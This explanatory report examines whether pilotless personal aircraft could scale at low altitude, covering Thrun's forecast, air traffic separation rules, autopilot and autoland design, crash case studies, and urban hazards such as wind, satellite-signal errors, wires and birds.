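# Could autonomous personal aircraft scale at low altitude? Traffic density, separation and autopilot reliability

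## Why would anyone expect pilotless aircraft before driverless cars?

A personal aircraft carries one to about five people on short trips, either for its owner or as a hired air taxi. Most recent designs are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically and so need a pad rather than a runway. NASA researchers class such flights as urban air mobility, which Thipphavong (2018) describes as traffic over metropolitan areas by aircraft that carry a few people, or an equivalent load of goods, on trips of about 100 nautical miles or less. Helicopters have made such trips in small numbers for decades. Newer companies want to make them cheaper and quieter and, eventually, to fly without a pilot.

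Removing the pilot requires more than an autopilot. An autopilot holds or follows a flight path that people have chosen, and those people remain responsible for the flight. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot on board and must choose its own response to at least some abnormal situations, such as a failed motor or a blocked landing pad, though a person on the ground may still supervise it. Kitty Hawk, a Californian eVTOL company, planned this arrangement for its Cora air taxi. On its website, as quoted by the US pilots' association AOPA, the company promised "self-flying software with expert human supervision".

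### The forecast

On 3 October 2019 Sebastian Thrun, then head of Kitty Hawk, told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco that autonomy would arrive sooner and spread further in the air than on the road (Alcock 2019, in the trade publication AIN). Thrun had led the Stanford team that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, and had then started Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo.

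Airscope's *Fly Pilotless Before Ride Driverless?* reports that Thrun expected pilotless aircraft first because a vehicle flying above the buildings and trees avoids the children, bicycles and cars it might hit on the ground. He predicted that Kitty Hawk's newest aircraft, the Heaviside, would carry paying passengers without a pilot within five years, or by about 2024. US rules did not then let Kitty Hawk fly its aircraft beyond the operator's line of sight, but Thrun expected the rules to change.

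Alcock remarked that Thrun "would say that, of course", since Kitty Hawk was developing Cora in partnership with Boeing. The commercial interest is real, but Thrun's argument does not depend on it. He was already making the argument in 2017, when Business Insider's *An ex-Googler says flying cars are 'completely crazy'* quoted him calling the air "so free of stuff and unused compared to the ground". Nusca (2017) noted that Thrun's company preferred "personal aircraft" to "flying cars" because the machines have no wheels.

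### The argument behind it

Thrun explained himself at greater length in December 2019 to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Sebastian Thrun*. His account of cars comes first, because the case for aircraft leans on it. A team can build a car that copes with 90% of everyday driving in a weekend, he said, and one that copes with 99% in a month. The last 1% would still mean a fatal accident every week. That remainder holds the couch on the highway, the deer in the headlights and the blown tyre, and there is no end to the variety. If rare events are what make driving hard, then a vehicle that meets fewer of them should be easier to automate. Three premises carry the argument from there to pilotless aircraft:

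1. Autopilots already fly airliners for most of each trip, so software can do the basic work of flying.
2. The sky is mostly empty, so an aircraft has little to run into.
3. Aircraft can broadcast their positions, so software need not guess where the others are.

The autopilot premise belongs more to the general case than to Thrun, who appealed to the way airlines manage traffic. The premise is well supported, and autopilots can even land an airliner. However, Hadhazy writes in *Aerospace America* that they land with the help of precise radio guidance from the airport, and that fewer than a hundred airports worldwide had paid for the equipment. Thrun also made a hardware argument. A helicopter has single parts whose failure kills everyone on board, whereas the Heaviside has eight motors and can take off and land on seven.

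Thrun argued that the sky is empty and suggested looking out of the window and counting the things flying. The most he had ever seen over the San Francisco Bay Area was six. He also said that stacking a hundred extra concrete lanes on Highway 101 would be ruinously expensive, whereas lanes in the air are virtual and can be added with software. He told Fridman there was "nothing hard about" keeping aircraft apart where their paths cross, because they can fly at different altitudes, as airliners between New York and San Francisco do.

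But the window test describes the sky of 2019, before the new aircraft were in it. In the same conversation Thrun said he fully expected tens or even hundreds of thousands of drones and eVTOLs overhead. A controller today speaks by radio to perhaps 20 aircraft on one frequency, which cannot work for 20,000, so he argued that digital messages would have to replace speech, much as phone networks already keep track of billions of handsets. Hadhazy reports a similar view from Parimal Kopardekar of NASA, who expected that air traffic control would itself have to become largely autonomous. But a traffic system has to find thousands of paths that do not meet as well as deliver messages, and a missed instruction to turn is much more dangerous than a dropped call.

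Aircraft can broadcast their positions directly to one another, which is their sharpest contrast with cars. Huei Peng, who directs an automated-vehicle centre at the University of Michigan, said of pedestrians, cyclists and stray objects that "they don't talk to you", so a car must infer what each will do next. How much broadcasting helps depends on how many of the objects in the air carry the equipment to do it.

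### Early objections

The researchers who spoke to Hadhazy declined to say whether self-driving cars or self-flying aircraft would prove harder, though several of them were trying to build the aircraft. Arne Stoschek had worked on autonomous cars before he took charge of Wayfinder, an Airbus project on autonomous flight. He described flight as a three-dimensional problem at about ten times the speed of a car, in which "you cannot stop if things go wrong". A car can brake and wait for help when its software cannot handle a situation. Stopping in traffic has its own dangers, but it is a fallback that works almost everywhere, and an aeroplane in cruise has no equivalent.

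The point is weaker for eVTOLs than for airliners. Air taxis would fly at speeds closer to those of cars, and most designs can hover. But hovering drains the battery quickly, so they can pause only briefly before they have to land.

Jack Langelaan, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, pointed to the consequences of collisions. Cars often collide without hurting anyone, but two aircraft that collide in flight will come down, possibly on people on the ground. This difference affects how many people die and also how developers learn, because a car company can study many minor collisions while an aircraft company has far fewer minor accidents to study.

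Langelaan and Kopardekar also doubted that height removes the rare events. Langelaan said that cameras already match human eyes and that the hard part is working out what the pictures mean. Kopardekar gave the example of an object on a runway, which a person recognises at once as a dry leaf and not a rock. Every flight begins and ends on the ground, where an aircraft faces hazards such as bicycles that it may avoid at 1,000 feet. A ten-minute hop also spends a much larger share of its time near the ground than an airline flight does.

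Peng objected that it is dangerous to build a vehicle that drives or flies itself but relies on a person to take over when it fails, because someone who has watched a screen for hours will lack the awareness and the time to act. He wanted manufacturers to go straight from systems that assist a driver to systems that complete the journey unaided. If he is right, decades of good service from autopilots do not mean that aviation is close to pilotless flight, because a crew has always been there to take over.

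### How aircraft keep apart now

Countries divide their airspace into classes. Air traffic controllers serve at least some of the flights in controlled airspace, but they don't keep aircraft apart in uncontrolled airspace. Airliners in the United States spend nearly all their time in controlled airspace, which also surrounds the busier airports. Away from airports, the lowest 700 or 1,200 feet is usually uncontrolled.

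Two sets of rules govern how pilots fly. Under visual flight rules, a pilot flies only in weather good enough to see in and stays clear of cloud. Under instrument flight rules, a pilot may fly in cloud by instruments and, in controlled airspace, follows a route and altitude that a controller has cleared. Under both, pilots must look for other aircraft and steer clear of them whenever the weather lets them see, a rule known as see-and-avoid. SkyGrid's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules* (2026) concludes that automated aircraft need rules of their own because existing rules rely on a pilot's eyes and a controller's services. SkyGrid, which works with Boeing and the air-taxi developer Wisk, has a commercial stake in that conclusion, but its description of the existing rules is accurate.

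An air traffic controller watches the positions of the flights in one block of airspace, works out which of them will come too close to each other, and tells pilots by radio to change heading, altitude or speed. The *ATM Operational Concept Document*, which the International Civil Aviation Organization presented to a conference of its member states in 2003, defines separation minima as the smallest displacements that keep the risk of collision acceptable. Under radar control, aircraft must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart en route, or 3 near an airport, unless they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically.

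A conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum, and a loss of separation is an actual one. Two airliners at the same altitude, 20 miles apart and on course to pass within 4 miles of each other, are in conflict. If nobody acts and they pass at 4 miles, they have lost separation, although neither was close to a collision. Software needs a specific minimum distance, whereas pilots who separate themselves by eye mostly work without one, because the rules tell them to stay well clear and leave the distance to their judgement.

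ADS-B fills some of the gaps left by eyesight and radar. An aircraft with ADS-B Out works out its own position, usually by satellite navigation, and broadcasts it about once a second. ADS-B In receives broadcasts from other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required ADS-B Out in specified airspace since 1 January 2020. FAA guidance lists Classes A, B and C, which cover airliner cruising levels and the areas around busier airports. ADS-B In is optional. On 17 November 2026, Senator Ted Cruz announced that the House and Senate had agreed in principle to require it for planes in crowded airspace, which the National Transportation Safety Board had urged since 2008, as CBS News reported in *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

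Some aircraft do not transmit ADS-B signals, many that do cannot receive them, and birds do neither. According to a summary in the magazine Flying, the FAA advises private pilots that ADS-B does not replace looking out of the window and can distract from it.

### Three layers of conflict management

ICAO divides collision prevention into three layers, which it added to its manuals in 2005 with *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept (Doc 9854)*. Designers of air-taxi traffic systems have adopted the same layers.

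Strategic conflict management comes first. Planners lay out routes, match the number of flights to what the airspace can hold, and adjust timings, mostly before take-off, so that fewer conflicts arise in the air. Hemmati, Ayalew and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Free Flight Scheduling Using Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, show how this might work for air taxis if the only tool is to hold a flight on the ground. Aircraft A leaves first, and aircraft B leaves later on a path that crosses A's. Both fly straight at constant speed. Let $P$ be the position of A relative to B at the moment B leaves, and $U$ the velocity of A relative to B. If their closest approach comes after that moment, the distance $d$ between them at that point satisfies

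$$d^2 = |P|^2 - \frac{(U \cdot P)^2}{|U|^2}.$$

The longer B waits, the further A has flown, so $P$ depends on the delay. Setting $d$ equal to the separation minimum gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions mark the start and end of the period in which B must not leave. The scheduler takes the flights in order, rules out the forbidden periods for each, and assigns the earliest time left.

Hemmati and colleagues ran a scaled-down simulation with trips of 15 to 30 seconds. The average delay rose from about 17 seconds with four aircraft to 33 seconds with seven, longer than the trips themselves. They made every path cross and kept all the aircraft at one altitude, which rules out Thrun's remedy of moving one of them up or down. They also assumed that every flight leaves on time and holds its speed, which wind and slow passengers would disrupt.

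Separation provision deals with the conflicts that remain after planning. It repeats four steps: detect a conflict from current positions and predicted paths, choose a solution, send it to the aircraft, and check that the aircraft carries it out. ICAO insists that everyone know beforehand who is responsible for this, and calls that party the separator. The separator can be a ground service or the aircraft's operator, and ICAO prefers the operator unless safety or the design of the system requires a service. With no pilot on board, software in the aircraft or a system on the ground has to do this work, and someone must be accountable for it.

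Collision avoidance is the last resort when separation has broken down. Airliners carry a device that tells the crew to climb or descend. ICAO does not let designers count such devices when they calculate whether a separation minimum is safe, so a company cannot justify flying its aircraft closer together by fitting better collision-avoidance equipment. The air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, urged system designers to respect the differences between the layers. Under visual flight rules, pilots use their eyes for both separation and collision avoidance, so an aircraft without a pilot loses both.

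The autopilot premise depends on why airliner autopilots work so well, how reliable an aircraft must be when it has no crew to take over, and what regulators will accept as proof. The empty-sky premise depends on what an aircraft encounters at low altitude over a city, how fast collision risk grows with traffic, and how much traffic anyone could direct there. The broadcasting premise depends on whether aircraft can avoid objects that do not broadcast. The record of cars and aircraft since 2019 is a test of the forecast itself and of any case for scaling up.

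## Why do airliner autopilots work so well?

An airliner autopilot has a narrow job. It measures how far the aircraft has strayed from the chosen path and corrects the error many times a second. Engineers have been refining autopilots since 1912, when the Sperry Corporation built the first gyroscopic one, and today's usually hold a path more precisely than pilots do by hand. But a flight also needs someone to choose the path, keep other traffic off it and notice when the instruments are wrong.

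### Holding a path

An autopilot makes its corrections in nested loops. The innermost loop holds the aircraft's attitude, meaning its pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and bank (how far the wings tilt). Gyroscopes measure the attitude, a computer compares it with the target, and motors called servos move the control surfaces until the two match. If a gust lifts one wing, this loop starts to level it within a fraction of a second.

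Holding attitude does not hold height, because an aircraft can sink slowly with its nose at a constant angle. A slower outer loop compares the measured height with the chosen height and calculates the pitch that would close the gap. That pitch becomes the inner loop's target. Suppose the speed $V$ is constant, $\theta$ is the pitch in radians above the angle for level flight, and the outer loop sets $\theta$ in proportion to the gap between the height $h$ and the chosen height $h_c$. For small angles,

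$$\frac{dh}{dt} \approx V\theta = Vk\,(h_c - h),$$

where the constant $k$ sets how strongly the loop reacts.

If $k$ is set to give one degree of pitch for every 200 feet of error, an airliner flying at 450 knots and 200 feet too low starts to climb at about 800 feet a minute. The pitch falls as the error shrinks, so the aircraft levels off gently, and after 15 seconds a little over a third of the error remains. The inner loop has to reach each new pitch much faster than that. Otherwise the outer loop reacts to an error that the last correction has not yet had time to fix, and the aircraft swings above and below its target height. *Successive loop closure*, a set of engineering notes, lists the difference in speed between the two loops among the values a designer must choose.

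Other outer loops hold a heading by setting the bank angle, and hold a speed by adjusting either thrust or pitch. Harder tasks, such as intercepting a course or tracking one in a crosswind, need more calculation. According to an FAA handbook, this is done by the flight director, a computer that also displays its commands so that a pilot can follow them by hand.

The flight management system is the top layer of an airliner's automation. Fehrm (2018), in *Bjorn's Corner*, describes the one on the Bombardier CSeries, a small airliner that Airbus now sells as the A220. It stores the route, with its altitudes and speeds, and a model of the aircraft's performance, which it uses to calculate when the aircraft has burned enough fuel to climb higher. It sends steering commands to a flight guidance computer, which turns them into attitudes and thrust settings. The autopilot and autothrottle then carry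 these out, unless the pilot flies by hand. The pilot can also override the programmed route from a control panel.

An airliner carries at least two complete systems for measuring speed and altitude, and a third for the standby instruments. It also has two inertial reference systems, which track its position and attitude by sensing its own motion. Fehrm's hierarchy covers the flight from after take-off until landing, and no software at any level decides where the aircraft should go.

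### Landing by radio beam

Automatic landing uses the same loops to follow a path that the airport supplies. British researchers developed it with British European Airways, whose base at Heathrow often closed in fog. One of the airline's Trident jets first landed automatically with passengers aboard on 10 June 1965.

A transmitter beyond the far end of the runway sends out two overlapping radio signals, one on each side of the centreline. The aircraft's receiver compares them, and when they are equally strong the aircraft is lined up. A second transmitter, beside the touchdown area, marks the descent path in the same way, usually at 3 degrees. The autopilot corrects any deviation from the centreline or the descent path. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground by timing an echo. At about 50 feet, the autopilot raises the nose while the autothrottle reduces thrust, so the aircraft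 settles onto the runway. Some systems keep steering along the centreline after touchdown.

The closer the aircraft gets to the runway, the less time it has to correct an error. At 180 knots, a small ten-second course correction takes about 3,000 feet. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft 300 feet up still has nearly 6,000 feet to go, but at 100 feet it has only about 2,000. The beams and the autopilot must therefore be most accurate near the ground, where the crew would have the least time to react to a fault.

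EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules for landing in poor visibility, distinguishes systems by what happens after a failure:

- A fail-passive system stops without throwing the aircraft off its path, and the pilot takes over. Two autopilots that check each other can achieve this, because a disagreement reveals a fault without showing which of them has it.
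- A fail-operational system completes the landing with what remains. Three autopilots can do this, because the two that agree can outvote the third. Two autopilots that each monitor themselves are another typical arrangement.

Designers of fail-operational systems also set an alert height of at least 100 feet. If a required backup fails above that height, the crew normally abandons the landing and climbs away, but if it fails below, they ignore the failure and continue. After a first failure the system becomes fail-passive, so a second failure would leave the landing to the pilot.

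Fail-operational systems must meet a much stricter standard of reliability than fail-passive ones. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) allows a fail-passive system to lose automatic control in the last part of the descent as often as once in a thousand approaches, because a pilot is there to land or climb away. The total loss of a fail-operational system must be "extremely remote", and the manufacturer still has to show that a pilot could safely take over by hand. An aircraft with no pilot could not use a fail-passive system as its only means of landing, and a fail-operational system would need a backup other than a pilot.

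Automatic landing can also reduce the number of aircraft an airport can handle. Aircraft near the runway reflect radio signals and can bend the beam that guides the landing, so controllers leave larger gaps between landings when crews depend on it. During a long spell of fog in December 2006, Heathrow's capacity fell from about 60 landings an hour to about 30, although most of the airlines using the airport had aircraft that could land automatically.

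Hadhazy describes an Airbus project to land aircraft without the beams. Engineers trained a neural network on real and simulated pictures of runways until it could recognise real ones from several kilometres away. That would let aircraft land at more places, but it would not show whether the runway was clear of other traffic.

### Who keeps the path clear?

Nothing in these loops detects another aircraft. If two airliners on autopilot are on course to collide, both autopilots will hold that course unless a person or a separate warning system intervenes. Accurate navigation can make a collision more likely, because aircraft that once strayed slightly to either side of a route now fly along its centre. In September 2006, a Gol Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided head-on over the Amazon, killing all 154 people on the 737. Both aircraft were on the same airway, precisely holding their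 assigned height of 37,000 feet.

Controllers normally prevent this by applying separation minima. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the horizontal distances for US controllers, and the FAA's *Chapter 4. IFR* sets the vertical ones. The usual values have several exceptions:

| Situation under US rules | Minimum |
|---|---|
| En route, below about 60,000 feet | 5 nautical miles |
| En route, up to about 23,000 feet, in designated areas with good surveillance | 3 nautical miles |
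| Around airports, with suitable radar coverage | 3 nautical miles |
| Last 10 miles of the approach to qualifying runways | 2.5 nautical miles |
| Vertical, up to about 41,000 feet | 1,000 feet |
| Vertical, above about 41,000 feet | 2,000 feet |

A controller may use the 2.5-mile minimum only if landing aircraft clear the runway within 50 seconds on average. Between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, the FAA's *Section 8. Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* allows 1,000-foot vertical spacing only for eligible aircraft, and others generally need 2,000 feet. A small aircraft landing behind one in the "heavy" class may need 6 miles because the larger aircraft's wake could roll it over. Personal aircraft that share runways with airliners would therefore sometimes need more room than the airliners do.

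Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each cover the five-mile minimum separation in under 20 seconds. To keep them at least that far apart, a controller has to see the conflict minutes earlier and know both planned routes.

People on the ground also do much of the planning, which prevents many unexpected situations before the crew switches on the autopilot. At a US airline, a licensed dispatcher plans the route, fuel and alternative airports with the captain and shares legal responsibility for the flight. Forecasters warn of storms and icing. Surveyors measure the runways and the obstacles around them, and technicians check the radio beams.

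### How often do crews step in?

It is hard to count the flights that would have crashed without a crew, because aviation records errors far more often than rescues. The broadest evidence on what crews do comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group, with members from the FAA and the industry, examined how crews use autopilots and flight management systems. It reviewed 734 incident reports filed by pilots and air traffic staff from 2001 to 2007, along with 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world. It also had data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights, and it interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

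The observers found that crews completed only one flight in ten as originally planned and programmed. Crews can change the programme for routine reasons, such as a new route from a controller or the need to avoid weather or a congested airport. Software could accept many of these changes through a data link, but a pilotless aircraft could not simply load a route before take-off and follow it.

Crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of the observed flights and with adverse weather on almost 60%. These figures do not measure how many flights were in danger. The weather category included everything from turbulence to thunderstorms without grading their severity, and most malfunctions do not lead to an accident or incident. Crews have checklists for many malfunctions, and a computer might follow these as well as a person does.

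Some malfunctions have no checklist, and others trigger several at once. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York. The captain decided to land on the Hudson River instead of trying to reach an airport, and US investigators concluded that this gave the people on board the best chance of survival. The Airbus's software also helped by protecting against a stall during the descent.

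The same report also contains evidence against pilots. Manual handling errors were a factor in more than 60% of the accidents it reviewed, and crews had selected the wrong autopilot mode in 27%. In 2004, for example, the pilots of a Pinnacle Airlines jet, flying without passengers, set the autopilot to climb at a fixed vertical speed. The autopilot followed the command, but the engines could not sustain that climb in the thin air, so the aircraft lost airspeed as it climbed to 41,000 feet. It then stalled, both engines stopped, and the two pilots died.

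The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's data cannot show whether an aircraft would be safer without pilots. Removing the crew would remove its errors, but also the interventions that prevent accidents, which few databases record. The group also selected events that involved flight path systems, so its percentages do not describe accidents in general. The data do show that crews and automation achieved the low accident rate together.

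Automation may also be weakening the crews who back it up. Operators and instructors told the group that they feared pilots were losing their manual skills, though few had direct evidence, because airlines rarely measured those skills. ACT ARC, a later FAA committee on airline training, warned that systems that process and display information for pilots could also erode skills and leave pilots less engaged.

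### When the sensors are wrong

The working group considered only accidents with a final report by July 2009. That excluded Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that had crashed on 1 June while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, as designed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without automatic stall protection.

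The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up and the aircraft had climbed, slowed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The automation had in effect failed passively, because it stopped and left the crew a flyable aircraft, but the handover to the crew failed. A pilotless aircraft would have to manage without a handover, perhaps by holding a pitch and thrust known to give a safe speed, as crews train to do. A computer could carry out that procedure, and some newer airliners can estimate their airspeed from other sensors. However, engineers would have to foresee each such failure and program a safe response to it.

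An automatic system called MCAS contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS lowered the nose when its inputs indicated a risk of stalling. It took the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled it up. The crashes killed 346 people.

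MCAS was not part of the autopilot, and it worked only when the pilots were flying by hand. But the crashes show what automation can do when it can move the controls and has nothing to check its information against. Hadhazy attributed them partly to pilots who did not know how to disengage the system, but the Ethiopian crew did cut the power to the motor that MCAS was driving. They then could not move the trim wheel by hand at such high speed, and they restored the power. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors.

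Comparing sensors would have caught the faulty one on the 737 MAX, but on the Air France flight it revealed only that something was wrong. An aircraft with two sensors can detect a disagreement, and one with three can reject a single faulty reading, but neither arrangement helps if ice blocks them all. Software can also undo the protection of spare sensors. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up suddenly near Perth after a software error let its computers use an accelerometer already identified as faulty. The autopilot was among the systems that received the bad data. The crew recovered control and landed safely.

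### Emergency autoland

Garmin, a US avionics company, announced Autoland for light aircraft in 2019. Unlike an airliner autopilot, Autoland chooses where to land. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and CBS News reports that it can also start by itself after a long period without pilot activity. The aircraft is close to autonomous during the emergency, because Autoland compares airports by weather, runway and fuel, flies to one, announces by radio what it will do, lands and stops the engine.

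Garmin confirmed that its Autoland system was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025 (AvBrief, *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*). A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025). It landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The FAA confirmed that an onboard emergency autoland system had been activated after the pilot lost contact with air traffic control (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*).

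Neither pilot was incapacitated. The Air Current explains that Autoland can start automatically after an emergency descent, which another Garmin system begins when cabin pressure falls. This is apparently what happened. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that, according to the operator, the pilots then chose to leave Autoland in control. Autoland flew the aircraft well, but it wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

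Controllers started clearing the way before they heard that message. At 2:05 p.m., according to AOPA, they were warning other traffic about the King Air, which was level at 18,000 feet over high ground, about 25 nautical miles from the airport. Five or six minutes later, the synthetic voice came on the tower frequency and announced a landing on runway 30R in 19 minutes. The tower cleared the King Air to land on any runway, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. When it was two miles out, the controller told another pilot to hold because the airport was closed, and could not say when it would reopen.

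The airfield was in use. Six months earlier, Zuck and Lane (2025) had told controllers there, in *BJC Air Traffic Restrictions*, that their airport led the country in the number of "potentially significant events", a category that includes runway incursions and safety incidents in the air. Autoland picked the airport and flew the approach, and controllers kept other traffic away from both.

Closing an airport for one aircraft in distress is reasonable, but no city could do it every time a personal aircraft arrived. The Colorado landing is good evidence that software can fly a small aircraft to a runway and stop it there without a pilot's help. Like the record of airliner autopilots, it shows that software can reliably follow a path within a system that other people manage, which falls short of autonomy.

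## What changes when aircraft fly low over a city?

Personal aircraft would probably cruise at about 1,000 to 3,000 feet, above nearly all buildings, but they would have to climb and descend among them. Much of the evidence about low flight comes from delivery drones and helicopters, and it applies better to an air taxi's climb and descent than to its cruise.

### Buildings, cranes and wires

Software can plan routes around buildings because they don't move and appear on maps, but a crane can go up between surveys. On 1 October 2025, staff at an Amazon drone-delivery site in Tolleson, Arizona, checked the surrounding area at about 6:58 a.m. and saw no obstructions. Workers put up a mobile crane just over a mile away between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49, in clear and calm weather, a drone on a planned route at about 200 feet hit the crane, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that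 republishes National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records.

NTSB Reports shows that a second Amazon drone hit the same crane at about 9:58. The first drone had taken less than two minutes to reach the crane after climbing away, so the second probably took off several minutes after the first crashed. Amazon's next survey was due around midday. More frequent surveys would have helped, and so would a rule that closes a route as soon as an aircraft on it disappears.

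Wires are harder to detect than cranes. On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone climbing away after delivering a package in a Detroit suburb hit a fibre-optic cable and damaged a garage (Javed and Schwartz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*).

Helicopters have a much longer record. Stadtmueller (2018), in *Rotorcraft Wire Strike Data*, found 227 wire-strike accidents that killed 144 people in US records going back to 1966. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on keywords and the older records are sparse. Pilots often fail to see wires because of glare, darkness or the angle of view. SlashGear's *Power Lines Can Cause Helicopter Crashes, But This Tool Helps Prevent Them* reports that research for the FAA ranks wires among the most frequent causes of helicopter accidents between 2016 and 2023.

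An air taxi on a normal trip would face less danger than these accidents suggest. Nearly a quarter of those in Stadtmueller's data happened during agricultural work such as crop spraying, and only 17% happened in cruise. The approaches to a vertiport, where eVTOLs take off, land and charge, would be surveyed. But an aircraft that has to land elsewhere in an emergency would face the same wires as a helicopter.

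### Gusts around tall buildings

Wind accelerates around walls and roof edges, turns along streets and breaks into eddies behind tall blocks. An aircraft descending past a tower can move from sheltered air into a strong crosswind within seconds. The control loops that hold its attitude and position must then correct a larger and faster disturbance than in open air, with less room for error.

Engineers measure how gusty wind is by its turbulence intensity, the typical size of the fluctuations in wind speed divided by the average speed. *Flow Interaction Between Urban Structures and Vertiport Platforms* (2026) simulated the wind around two full-scale blocks and found intensities of up to 38% near the first one. At that intensity, a wind averaging 10 metres a second would typically fluctuate by nearly 4 metres a second, with occasional much stronger gusts. The maximum intensity near the second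 block was 40% lower because the first one sheltered it, so the choice of vertiport site could matter as much as the design of the aircraft.

Measurements in real cities also show rough air. *Field Measurements of the Airflow in the Urban Environment* (2024) describes drone flights from two hospitals in central Montréal, with wind sensors on the drone and on rooftops along the way. The researchers recorded high wind speeds and strong turbulence, which affected how steadily the drone flew. In *Wind Tunnel Testing of RPAS in Representative Urban Flow Fields*, Wall, Barber and colleagues (2024) found that the strongest wind in which a small drone could hover safely depended on turbulence. A wind limit set over an open airfield may therefore be too high for a rooftop.

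In *Urban Wind Effects on UAV Operations in Building-Dense Low-Altitude Airspace*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) modelled how often such winds would push a light drone towards a building in Shanghai or Beijing. They simulated thousands of short flights from each point on a grid, with and without wind, and scored how close each flight came to an obstacle, from 0 for ample room to 1 for a collision or a breach of the safety margin.

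At the 80-metre level in Shanghai, wind changed the typical score by less than 0.0001, but it raised the score by at least 0.012 at the worst tenth of points. At 100 metres, that increase was less than half as large. These scores do not convert into collision probabilities. In one example, simulated flights started about 60 metres from a building. All of them stayed clear in still air, but wind carried some into the building within six seconds.

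Wind generally strengthened with height while the number of nearby obstacles fell, so the windiest places were often not where wind reduced clearance most. A planner therefore needs to know where gusts occur near walls, which a city-wide wind forecast does not show.

An air taxi weighs far more than the drone in this model and would usually fly faster, so the same gust would move it less. *U3DWind* (2026), which presents a dataset of urban winds, cites simulations in which aircraft with low weight relative to their wing area had the most trouble. Gusts probably affect air taxis less than drones but more than airliners.

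### Satellite signals between buildings

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the time the signal takes to arrive. Buildings can cause errors in this distance, as Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues (2026) explain in *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons*. If reflections arrive along with the direct signal, the calculated distance can be too long or too short. If a building blocks the direct signal and the receiver picks up only a reflection, the distance is too long because the reflection has travelled further.

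The extra distance can be large. Suppose a receiver is $w$ metres from a flat wall and the satellite is at an angle $E$ above the horizon, directly opposite the wall. A signal that bounces off the wall travels

$$\Delta = 2w\cos E$$

further than the direct signal. With the wall 50 metres away and the satellite 30 degrees up, that is about 87 metres. The error in the final position is usually smaller, because the receiver combines many satellites and can reject one that disagrees with the rest. Among towers it may have few good signals left to compare, and receivers at street level are often wrong by tens of metres.

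Receivers can use standard models to correct errors from satellite clocks and the atmosphere. Ahmed and colleagues note that no general correction exists for reflections, because they depend on the buildings around the receiver. An aircraft can use a three-dimensional city map to predict which satellites a building will block, but the map has to be kept current, which is the same problem Amazon had with the crane. Cameras or laser scanners can check the surroundings directly, and motion sensors can show when a sudden jump in position is impossible.

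Above the rooftops, the receiver has a clear view of most of the sky, so the problem largely disappears in cruise. It returns during the descent, when the aircraft most needs an accurate position. Airport landing beams, by contrast, become more accurate as the aircraft gets closer, because a given error in angle means a smaller error in distance.

A wrong position also weakens the case for broadcasting, because ADS-B Out would send that position to every aircraft nearby while the autopilot precisely followed the wrong path.

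### Gaps in radio and radar coverage

Radar, ADS-B and most control links need a nearly straight path between the two ends. Over flat ground, the greatest distance in nautical miles is roughly

$$d \approx 1.23\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right),$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the aircraft and the antenna in feet. With an antenna 50 feet up, an airliner at 35,000 feet is in range at about 240 miles, and an aircraft at 500 feet at about 36. Buildings reduce the distance further. A tower can hide an aircraft from a radar a mile away, and two aircraft on opposite sides of it may not receive each other's broadcasts until one of them comes round the corner.

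Thrun's comparison with phone networks also works less well in the air. Phone companies point their antennas down towards streets and buildings, so an aircraft above them may receive only a weak signal from the nearest mast, along with interference from many others that a person on the ground would not pick up. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that networks with fixed coverage on the ground serve aircraft poorly. The Montréal crews had to watch for radio interference during flights and avoid conditions in which they might lose the control link.

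Operators could measure the signal along each route and add masts where it is weak. *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility* (Vinogradov, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also suggests using several independent networks. Even so, an aircraft that depends on a ground supervisor must remain safe when the link drops, which in a city may happen close to an obstacle.

### Birds, helicopters and small drones

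In FAA records, roughly seven in ten bird strikes happen at or below 500 feet, although airliners spend only a minute or two of each flight that low. Slower flight reduces the damage, because a bird hits an aircraft flying at 130 knots with about a quarter of the energy it would have at 250 knots. But an eVTOL has several exposed propellers, and a flock could damage more than one.

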